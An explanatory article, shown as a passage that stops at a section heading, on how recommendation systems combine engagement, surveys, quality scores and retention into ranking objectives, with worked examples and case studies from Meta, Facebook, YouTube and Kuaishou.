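A survey also makes people pay equal attention to everything. In ordinary use they scroll past most posts, and one or two that stand out may determine how they feel afterwards. An average over twenty tweets gives those posts no extra weight. People answering several questions about each tweet may also get tired and answer carelessly, although Milli and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks.

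Reactions to single posts may not last, either. Readers in Milli and colleagues' study felt worse about the other political side right after reading tweets the algorithm had picked. But Guess and colleagues found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between the parties over periods of up to three months. The feelings may fade, or the accounts people follow may produce them in either feed. Neither study could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and writers adjusted.

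The result of such a check also depends on which question users are asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. The first kind would have scored higher in a survey that asked only "Did you enjoy this?", despite these drawbacks.

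## Adding surveys, quality scores and long-term outcomes to the objective

Engineers usually add three kinds of measure to an objective based on predicted engagement. Item-level surveys ask users about a specific item, for instance whether it was worth their time. Quality scores rate an item regardless of who sees it, so a misleading headline gets the same low score for everyone. Long-term outcomes cover what happens to users over weeks or months. The one platforms care about most is retention, or whether users keep coming back.

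Predicted survey answers and quality scores can join the weighted sum as extra terms:

score(user, item) = engagement terms + a × predicted answer(user, item) + b × quality(item)

Retention can't be added directly to the score used to rank items, because it describes a person rather than an item. Platforms instead use it to evaluate the weights in that score, or look for a same-day measure that predicts it.

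People who work on these systems often complain that critics overlook how much platforms already use signals other than engagement. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that Instagram refuses to recommend some sensationalist or misleading posts however much engagement they attract. It also ranks short videos partly on surveys of what people find entertaining. YouTube tells video makers that its system learns whether viewers are satisfied as well as how much they watch. At an industry workshop described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), five of the seven platforms present were already using item-level surveys.

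Few large platforms rank by engagement alone. But a term can be in the score and hardly affect it, and platforms seldom publish the weights. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes the typical score as a weighted average of predicted engagement with hundreds of adjustments, so engagement probably still determines most of the score.

### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

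The survey should go to a random sample of views, because likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, and a random survey at least gives everyone else a chance to be asked. Very few people reply, though. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recommender system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of views. Under 2 per cent of those questionnaires get a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

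Kuaishou surveys users about a video only if they have watched seven seconds or half of it, so that they have something to judge. This misses the videos people swipe away at once, which may be the ones they like least. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users about videos whether or not they had skipped them.

Each survey has room for one question, and small changes in wording affect the answers. Workshop participants often got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would anger other people. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

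Although users give the answers, a platform can also bring its own views into a survey through its choice of wording. According to Cunningham, companies often try several questions and keep one whose answers agree with their internal measures of quality, which is how Facebook came to ask users whether posts were "good for the world".

The next job is to correct for who answers. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that ratings were higher where response rates were higher. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 heavy users, of whom 10 per cent answer, and 1,000 occasional users, of whom 2 per cent answer. If 80 per cent of the heavy users' answers and 40 per cent of the occasional users' answers are "satisfied", the raw total is 88 out of 120, or 73 per cent. The usual correction multiplies each answer by

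1 / P(this person answers)

so a heavy user's answer counts 10 times and an occasional user's 50 times. The satisfied share falls to 60 per cent.

Reweighting works only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. If contented occasional users are more willing to reply than annoyed ones, the 60 per cent figure is still too high. Even so, the correction seems to help. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, applied it to TikTok's surveys, and in a live test the share of answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5 per cent. They warn that some people may tap an answer at random, which reweighting cannot fix.

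The platform then trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any candidate item. Records of behaviour outnumber survey answers so heavily that a single model trained on both would learn almost nothing from the answers. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers a small, separate set of parameters, which behavioural data can't overwrite. A further training step shifts the main ranking towards the videos these parameters score highly. In a seven-day test in one part of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 per cent, "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7 per cent, and watch time rose by 0.6 per cent.

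Individual survey answers remain hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This is partly because people are inconsistent. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites evidence that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing someone a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it.

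A correlation of 0.2 is weak, but not as weak as it looks. Predictions based on the exact chance that each of the five videos would be rated "worth the time" would reach only about 0.41, because a video with an 80 per cent chance of a "yes" still gets a "no" 20 per cent of the time.

Weak predictions can cancel the benefit of adding the survey at all. If the service adds "worth the time" to engagement with a weight of 1, the exact chances put the explainer first with 1.25. The favourite and the accident tie on 1.20, and the quarrel drops off the screen with 1.00. But a model trained on few, noisy answers tends to keep its predictions close to the average. If every prediction moves halfway towards the average of 0.45, the scores become:

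| Video | Engagement | Cautious prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, the accident | 0.75 | 0.450 | 1.200 |
| B, the favourite | 0.70 | 0.475 | 1.175 |
| A, the quarrel | 0.80 | 0.325 | 1.125 |
| C, the explainer | 0.45 | 0.625 | 1.075 |
| D, the dull clip | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

The viewer now sees the same three videos as when ranking uses engagement alone. Doubling the weight would restore the better order in this case, but it would also double the effect of any wrong prediction.

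### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described how it had added a survey to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day its system picks some viewing sessions at random and shows viewers the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then convert each one to a yes or no. The User True Interest Survey model is trained to predict a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, along with other features of the user and the video, so it doesn't have to rely only on a small number of answers.

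Meta compared the model with its previous rule for guessing people's interests. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirm, and recall is the share of real matches that the method finds.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures imply that about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos were real matches. Picking videos at random would therefore have given a precision of 39 per cent, only nine points below the old rule. Labelling every video "no match" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

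The rule did badly partly because it relied on past engagement with predefined clusters of interests. In an abstract from ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* (2025), Lv, Hogg and colleagues explain that such rules easily fall into a feedback loop. A user who gets football videos watches some of them, and the system counts this as evidence of an interest in football.

The system now gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and ranks those with a low one further down. The model also helps find candidate videos before ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Violations of content rules fell by 0.3 per cent. A system trained on a survey question ought to score better on that question, so the changes in engagement and violations are more informative.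 Meta also says that retention improved, but gives no figure.

However, the survey measures whether people are interested in what they see, not whether they benefit from it. Someone who watches strangers argue every night could truthfully answer "a great deal", and the model would learn to recommend more of the same. The survey can correct mistakes about what interests people, which are evidently common, but it can't identify interests they would rather not have encouraged.

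### Scores that are the same for every viewer

Platforms get quality scores from paid raters, from models trained on the raters' labels, or from simple rules. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", a rough stand-in for insight. Facebook found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that pleased only one side, so the mix of people who engage can serve as a quality score.

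Cunningham argues that ranking by engagement needs quality scores because the most clickable headlines are false more often than average. Honest publishers can choose only among true headlines, while dishonest publishers can also make them up. Readers learn to be sceptical, but they don't stop clicking entirely because some intriguing headlines are true.

Demoting poor material tends to reduce engagement at first. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen compared with users who didn't get the change.

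Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms for clickbait and for pages full of adverts had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Cunningham and colleagues say that launch tests typically run for one or two weeks. A company that judged by watch time or activity over that period would probably have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's quality terms. Both long-run results come from books and are given without figures, so they are better evidence that the effect can change direction over time than of how much a platform could gain.

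However, Cunningham reports that reducing nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship often lowers retention, apparently because some people come back for them. A platform that wants less of this material needs another reason to accept the loss, such as safety or keeping advertisers happy. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time" to favour videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public, but hadn't yet decided how it would work.

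Someone also has to decide what content counts as trashy, and companies dislike being seen making that decision. Cunningham says that in 2020 Facebook told its news feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk only about user preferences.

### Retention and its stand-ins

Company leaders value engagement mainly because it brings people back, and would generally give up much of it for more daily users. But retention is very hard to optimise directly. Suppose someone watches 200 videos on Monday and returns on Tuesday. The platform can't tell from its logs which videos brought them back, or whether they would have returned anyway. It can only infer a video's effect from experiments.

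Finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large experiments, each running for months, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Past data are plentiful, but people who write long comments differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether they return.

Platforms therefore look for quick signals that predict retention. Workshop participants found that actions requiring more time, effort or intent usually predicted it better. Bookmarking a post, for example, tends to be a better predictor than clicking on it.

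Bakhshi and colleagues compared survey questions on a large social media platform. They asked some users how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users about interests or about whether the video was worth their time. They then added each kind of answer to a model that predicted whether the person would come back the next day.

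| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

A second model predicts the probability, p, that a user would say they were likely to return for more posts like a given video. The ranking changes only when this prediction is fairly confident:

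- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus, α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)

A video at 0.80 gains α, one at 0.50 keeps its score, and one at 0.18 loses 0.20β. In a 14-day test, reported content fell by 1.4 per cent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by only 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026.

That gain is small for a question that improved the forecast so much. One likely reason is that an answer can help predict a visit that the video didn't cause. For example, a person who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" about almost any video. Bakhshi and colleagues say that the results cover only short periods and don't establish longer-term value to users.

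Retention is also a proxy. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return as long as visits leave them even slightly better off. People with a strong habit may return even when visits don't make them better off, as smokers keep buying cigarettes.

Measuring well-being would avoid this, but well-being hardly changes in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. Narrower questions work better. One platform found it could reduce teenagers' reports of unwanted contact from strangers, but that making people happier in general was much harder.

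### Value as a hidden variable

Even a score that includes surveys and quality terms usually has hand-chosen weights for likes, replies and clicks. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose learning from data how strongly each action indicates that a user values an item. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The designer picks one trusted signal as an anchor and specifies how it relates to V. The system then estimates how the other actions relate to V from how they occur alongside the anchor.

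They tested this on Twitter notifications, with the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, and that half of all notifications are valued. In an invented example, people press the button on 1 per cent of notifications. All the presses must come from the unvalued half, so the rate there is 2 per cent. If the rate is only 0.2 per cent among tweets that people replied to, about a tenth of those tweets were unvalued, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 0.9.

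This simple calculation fails if an action affects whether users press the button as well as reflecting value. People tend to open a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so opened tweets attract more presses. If the rate among opened tweets were 2.4 per cent, the same arithmetic would imply that users did not value 120 per cent of them. Milli, Belli and Hardt encountered this problem, and their full model includes a link from opening a tweet to pressing the button. The table gives the probability that a user values a tweet after each action.

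| Action | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the notifications tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opens from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watches a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicks a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stays more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The objective is then the probability of value given everything the user did, instead of a sum with hand-picked weights. It can also account for combinations of actions. A long stay in the app raised the probability from 0.685 to 0.906 if the user had opened the notification from the home screen. It made almost no difference after a click inside the app, where the user already was (0.641, against 0.652 for a click alone).

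The designer still makes several large assumptions. To estimate the effect of opening a tweet, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that nobody valued any of the random ones, which can't be quite true. They checked that the resulting order of actions was sensible but did not test it against users' survey answers, though they list this as another way to validate such a measure. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for short videos. It treats questionnaire answers as an approximation of true satisfaction and measures how far rankings based on behaviour depart from them.

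The choice of anchor matters most because it defines value for the system. Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against using likes as the anchor, since people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is imperfect too, because someone in a furious argument is unlikely to press it, and the model may then count their angry replies as strong evidence that they value the tweet.

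## Combining several objectives into one ranking

Even a good estimate of how much someone values a video doesn't capture how new it is to them or how likely it is to upset them. A service with several such goals needs a rule for ranking videos when the goals conflict. Most services add up the predictions for each video, and other methods exist largely to do what a sum can't.

### Weighted sums

The weighted sum in X's feed works for any set of goals:

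score(i) = w₁ × s₁(i) + w₂ × s₂(i) + …

Here s₁(i) is item i's score on the first goal, w₁ is the weight on that goal, and so on. Suppose the service in the five-video example weights engagement at 0.5, "worth the time" at 0.3 and novelty at 0.2.

| Video | From engagement | From worth | From novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, the accident | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.630 |
| C, the explainer | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.140 | 0.605 |
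| B, the favourite | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| A, the quarrel | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| D, the dull clip | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.355 |

The explainer rises from fourth place to second, and the quarrel drops from first to fourth. The accident video now ranks first because it does fairly well on all three goals and the score has no term for distress. Subtracting a tenth of the chance of distress from each score would put the explainer narrowly ahead, 0.604 to 0.600, although a limit may be more suitable for harm than a penalty.

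The weights set an exchange rate between the goals. With engagement weighted at 0.5 and "worth the time" at 0.3, any gain in engagement above 0.03 outweighs a loss of 0.05 in "worth the time", whether the video is excellent or terrible. A weighted sum therefore suits goals where a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. It is also quick to compute and easy to adjust, and anyone can see from the table why a video ranked where it did.

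Some services multiply scores instead of adding them. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-made formula at Kuaishou that multiplied a function of predicted watch time by a function of the predicted chance of an "effective" view, and by similar terms for other predictions. With multiplication, an item that scores near zero on one goal ranks low however well it does on the others, which makes sense if every goal is essential.

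### The Pareto front

One video dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of videos that no other video dominates. If the only goals are engagement and "worth the time", the explainer (0.45 and 0.80) dominates the dull clip (0.15 and 0.30), so the dull clip is not on the front. The other four videos are on the front, so choosing one of them over another means accepting a lower score on one of the two goals.

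Goals don't always conflict. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) cites work on playlists in which choosing songs that fitted together better also made the recommendations more accurate in some cases. A service where this happens is not on the Pareto front, so it can improve on one goal without doing worse on another.

Suppose a recommender ranks videos by a weighted sum, with weight w on engagement and 1 − w on "worth the time". If both weights are positive, the top-ranked video is always on the Pareto front, but some videos on the front cannot rank first for any value of w.

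| Weight on engagement | Video ranked first |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.538 | C, the explainer |
| About 0.538 to 0.833 | E, the accident |
| Above about 0.833 | A, the quarrel |

The old favourite, B, never comes first, because it beats the accident only if w is under 0.5 and the explainer only if w is over about 0.545. On a graph of engagement against worth, B lies slightly below the straight line from the explainer to the accident, and a weighted sum always scores at least one end of such a line higher than a point beneath it.

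B never ranks first as w rises, even though it is almost as engaging as the accident video, slightly more likely to be worth the time and far less likely to upset anyone. An engineer who raised w gradually would see the top video switch directly from the explainer to the accident, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

The Pareto front is most useful for discarding bad options before anyone chooses weights, but it discards fewer of them as the number of goals grows. If we add novelty as a goal, all five videos are on the front, including the dull clip, because it is the most novel.

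### Floors and prices

A service can instead maximise one goal and require a minimum on another:

maximise engagement(i) subject to worth(i) ≥ 0.5

Only the favourite and the explainer meet this floor, and the favourite has the higher engagement, so it ranks first. Floors suit cases where the service owes somebody a minimum. Jannach's example is a job site that has to get each paid advert a certain number of relevant views.

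A floor on every item is brittle, though. The accident misses by 0.05, and predictions of survey answers are much less accurate than that. The service can set the floor on the average over many recommendations instead, using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price for "worth the time":

score(i) = engagement(i) + λ × worth(i)

After each visit the system adjusts the price:

new λ = λ + η × (0.5 − worth of the video shown), or zero if that is negative

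The price rises while the videos fall short of the floor and drops when they exceed it. The constant η sets the speed. With η = 1 and a starting price of zero, a service that shows one video per visit behaves like this:

| Visit | Price λ | Video shown | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, the quarrel | 0.20 |
| 2 to 13 | 0.30 rising to 0.85 | E, the accident | 0.45 |
| 14 | 0.90 | C, the explainer | 0.80 |
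| 15 to 20 | 0.60 rising to 0.85 | E, the accident | 0.45 |
| 21 | 0.90 | C, the explainer | 0.80 |

From then on the service shows the accident six times as often as the explainer. Average worth is 0.50, exactly at the floor, and average engagement is 0.707, slightly above the favourite's 0.70. But viewers never see the favourite, because for any given weight on worth the score is still a weighted sum. The average chance of distress is 26 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the favourite.

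A floor such as "worth of at least 0.5" is incomplete until someone decides whether it applies to each video, each user or the whole service. If it applies to the average across all users, a company could meet it by giving some users very good feeds that offset other users' very bad ones.

Unlike a fixed weight, a Lagrange multiplier adjusts when the catalogue changes. Managers can also use it to estimate how much engagement they would lose by raising the floor. The explainer and the accident tie when the multiplier is about 0.86, so raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.51 would lower average engagement by about 0.0086.

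### Conflicts during training

Goals can also conflict earlier, during training. A single network often predicts several things with shared parameters. Each goal has a loss, which measures how badly the model does on it, and a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients with fixed weights and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients conflict, this step can improve the model on one goal and make it worse on another.

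Multiple-gradient descent chooses new weights at every step. With two gradients, g₁ and g₂, it finds the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combination as short as possible, then moves against it:

d = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₂, with α chosen to minimise |d|²

new θ = θ − η d

Suppose the model has just two parameters, with g₁ = (3, −1) for engagement and g₂ = (−1, 1) for "worth the time". The plain average is (1, 0). A small step against it lowers the engagement loss at a rate of 3 but raises the "worth the time" loss at a rate of 1. The shortest combination has α = 0.3, which gives d = (0.2, 0.4). A small step against d lowers both losses at a rate of 0.2, so engagement improves much more slowly than with the plain average, but "worth the time" improves too.

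When no small step can lower both losses, d is zero and training stops. This makes the method useful when several goals share a model and none of them should get worse. But it stops at the first compromise it reaches, which depends on where training began. The direction of each step also depends on the units of the losses, so multiplying one loss by ten changes it. If the model produces a separate prediction for each goal, the service still needs one of the other methods to combine them into a ranking.

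### How companies choose the weights

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually pick the weights based on live tests, user surveys and their own judgement. They can't try every combination, because ten weights with five possible values each make nearly ten million.

Some companies narrow the search with methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next combination to try. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* that this still produces one set of weights for everybody. People differ in how they show that they like something. On Kuaishou, new users follow accounts at more than twice the rate of the most active users (He and colleagues). People also tend to respond to film and television clips by watching for longer, and to music by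 liking, following or saving.

Combining scores on different scales also causes problems. A leaked TikTok formula that Milli, Pierson and Garg quote adds the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the expected playing time. If an engineer switched that time from seconds to minutes without changing its weight, playing time would count for a sixtieth as much. In the five-video example, novelty could outweigh the other objectives if it were measured in bits. A video that one user in 1,000 has watched scores about 10 bits, so at a weight of 0.2 it would gain 2 points, while engagement and worth together can contribute at most 0.8.

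Replacing each score with the item's rank among the candidates removes the differences in units, but a video that ranks first on a goal by a small margin then gains as much as one that ranks first by a large margin.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report from internal documents that in 2019 the average Facebook post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but this made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

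Short experiments also favour weights that produce quick results. *Uncertainty as Remedy* describes a seven-day test with 5 per cent of the main feed's traffic in each group. Seven days is long enough to detect a change in watch time, but not a benefit that takes months to appear, like the one YouTube saw after demoting "trashy" videos.

### Value, noise and gaming

Milli, Pierson and Garg work out what the weights should be in a simple model. Two creators compete for one user, who would on reflection value one creator's item more. For each action, the model has a measure of value, which is how much more likely the user is to take that action on the better item, and a variance, which is how noisy the system's predictions of the action are. If the errors are independent, the best weights for the user are proportional to

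value(action) / variance(action)

Suppose a "love" reaction is 0.30 more likely on the better item and a click only 0.10 more likely. Loves are rare, so their predictions have a variance of 0.09, against 0.01 for clicks. The formula gives loves a weight of 3.3 and clicks a weight of 10, even though a click reveals less about which item is better. With these weights, the better item ranks first 84 per cent of the time. Weighting the actions by value alone, which gives loves three times the weight of clicks, achieves only 78 per cent. This is a reasonable argument for keeping clicks in the score and for collecting more data on the actions that reveal more.

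The two creators in the model can spend effort to attract a particular user action, for instance by writing clickbait titles. At equilibrium they spend the same amount and their efforts cancel out, so the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy an action is to game. The creators would prefer weights on actions that are hard to game, because they would waste less effort.

The result about users assumes that the effort doesn't change what the item is worth. If chasing comments makes the posts nastier, users lose as well.

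Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on widely viewed links from 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" as the sign of value and judged other reactions by their correlation with it. They used each month's weights to rank the next month's links. The formula produced more value by this measure than weighting by value alone or using Facebook's own weights, and its top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources.

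The gain in value depends on "love" reactions being a reliable sign of value. Nobody ran the ranking live, so publishers had no chance to adapt to it. The formula also gave "wow" one of the two largest weights. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's researchers later found that "wow" reactions were more common on toxic posts and misinformation, which is a reason to be cautious about using those weights elsewhere.

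### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and the company decided to reorganise its feed around "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, quotes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which staff asked how to choose the weights rigorously "in a little over one month". They settled on these:

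| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a number reflecting how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), also based on internal documents, reports 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP. A comment needed only about five different words to be significant, so an insult could score as many points as a message of condolence.

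Facebook based the weights on a good deal of research. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. But this is mostly evidence about what feedback means to the people exchanging it. There is much less evidence here about whether a post is worth reading for everyone else, which the weights were then used to judge.

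The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Accounts of the documents conflict on whether people spent more or less time in the feed. In surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and politicians soon adapted. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Facebook's analysts found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They found the same pattern for 13 other publishers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have other reasons to post negative content, but several in other countries told Facebook much the same.

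Facebook began giving emoji reactions five points in 2017, before the wider overhaul. Merrill and Oremus's headline singles out anger, but a critic in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions had the same weight. A 2020 document partly supports the critic. It lists 11 billion "love" reactions a week and 429 million angry ones, so love reactions earned the extra points about 25 times as often. But Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The extra points could therefore raise those posts' scores substantially, even though angry reactions were rare overall.

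Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook didn't change. If so, the old weights weren't on the Pareto front. Facebook had rejected similar cuts that staff proposed in 2019.

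### Letting a model combine the predictions

Kuaishou has since replaced its hand-made formula with a model that compares about 500 candidate videos at once. He and colleagues train it to agree with each of the existing predictions about which of two videos is better, and with what users did afterwards. A video that someone both liked and shared should rank above one they only liked. The weight on each prediction changes during training:

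weight = ranking quality before the latest update / ranking quality after it

If an update makes the model worse at ranking by predicted comments, the next update gives comments more weight. Multiple-gradient descent has a similar aim, but it searches for an update that avoids the decline instead of correcting for it afterward.

He and his colleagues compared the model with the old formula in live tests in two parts of the app. The last column shows a version with fixed training weights, which they tested in the first part.

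| Measure | First part | Second part | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +1.39% | +1.20% | +1.23% |
| Watch time | +1.54% | +2.28% | +1.69% |
| Videos viewed | +1.04% | +3.00% | −1.30% |
| Likes | +0.44% | −0.27% | −1.49% |
| Follows | +0.21% | +0.38% | −1.39% |
| Comments | +0.70% | +0.64% | −7.41% |
| Shares | +0.33% | +1.04% | −8.09% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.20% | +0.13% | not given |

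Fixed weights raised watch time slightly more than adaptive weights did, but comments and shares fell sharply. Adaptive weights avoided those drops, though likes fell slightly in the second part of the app.

An earlier version of the model predicted both watch time and interactions better on past data, but interactions fell when it went live. He and colleagues attribute the drop to viewers' limited time. If a viewer has 20 seconds, a 20-second video with a 0.8 chance of a like yields 0.8 expected likes. A 5-second video with a 0.4 chance and a 10-second video with a 0.7 chance together yield 1.1, with 5 seconds left. The final model therefore divides each predicted interaction by the predicted watch time. Without that division, shares fell by 10.8 per cent compared with the old formula.

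These gains are large for a mature service and show that hand-set formulas can leave a lot of room for improvement. But the table measures only engagement and retention, so the results don't show how predicted survey answers or quality scores would fare if a model of this kind included them among its goals.

### Who sets the exchange rate

When an algorithm sets the weights, people still choose how to trade off the goals, though this can be easy to miss. Xia and colleagues trained a model for Kuaishou's live shopping service, where it raised purchases by 2.6 per cent. For each goal, they measured how often the model ranked an item that a user acted on above one that the user didn't, and they added up the results. This sum counts a point of accuracy on likes as much as a point on purchases. That may be a sensible choice, but a different sum would have produced a different model.

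Experiments can at least show what trade-offs are available. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, describes a plan for a month-long test of three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. One removed the ranking score's prediction of how much people further down the sharing chain would reshare a post. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, sessions and meaningful social interactions. Such a test can show that one option is worse on every measure, but the company would still have to judge how many sessions it should give up to make a riot less likely.

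At Facebook, that decision went to Mark Zuckerberg. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing the same prediction more widely. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was Facebook's points for meaningful interaction. In effect, he set a minimum for engagement and let his staff reduce harm as far as that allowed. They could as easily have set a limit on harm and maximized engagement within it, which would probably have produced a different feed.

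Companies could give users some of this power by letting them set their own weights. They could also publish the floors and weights they use so that outsiders could debate them. Facebook's staff debated the company's weights privately, often over very small details. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal discussion of whether comments made of stickers deserved fewer points. Metz reports that when the company was choosing between 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction in July 2020, the ranking staff asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable".

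## Composing the whole list for novelty and variety

A weighted sum scores each video without considering the others in the list. But a second explainer on the same subject by the same creator is worth less to someone who has just watched the first. The two have nearly the same predictions, so they get nearly the same score and end up next to each other, whatever the weights are. A novelty term doesn't help, because it compares each video with the viewer's viewing history, and both explainers are new to the viewer.

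Castells and Jannach describe the alternative of assigning a value to a whole list instead of to each item. Ten items from a set of 100 can be chosen and ordered in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways, which is far too many to check. Services therefore build the list one item at a time, or take a ranked list and remove the repetition.

### Why the ten best items can make a poor list

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) explains the problem using the example of a viewer who wants a romance on 70 per cent of evenings and an action film on the other 30 per cent. The service doesn't know which genre the viewer wants on a given evening. The appeal of films in the wanted genre follows an exponential distribution, with the average set here at 1, so a few films are far better than the rest. Films in the other genre are worth nothing that night.

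The viewer will watch only one of the ten films, so only the best one on the list matters. The best of k films in the wanted genre has an expected appeal of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. An eighth romance therefore adds only 0.7/8 = 0.0875, less than the 0.3/3 = 0.1 that a third action film adds. If the service instead added up the expected appeal of all ten films, it would choose ten romances, because each romance contributes 0.7 and each action film 0.3.

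| List of ten | Total expected appeal | Expected appeal of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 romances, 5 action films | 5.0 | 2.28 |

Some of the supposed conflict between accuracy and variety thus comes from adding up the items' scores as if the viewer would watch them all. The argument is weaker for an autoplay feed, where people watch much of what comes up. It also assumes that viewers can spot the best film on the list.

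### Maximal marginal relevance

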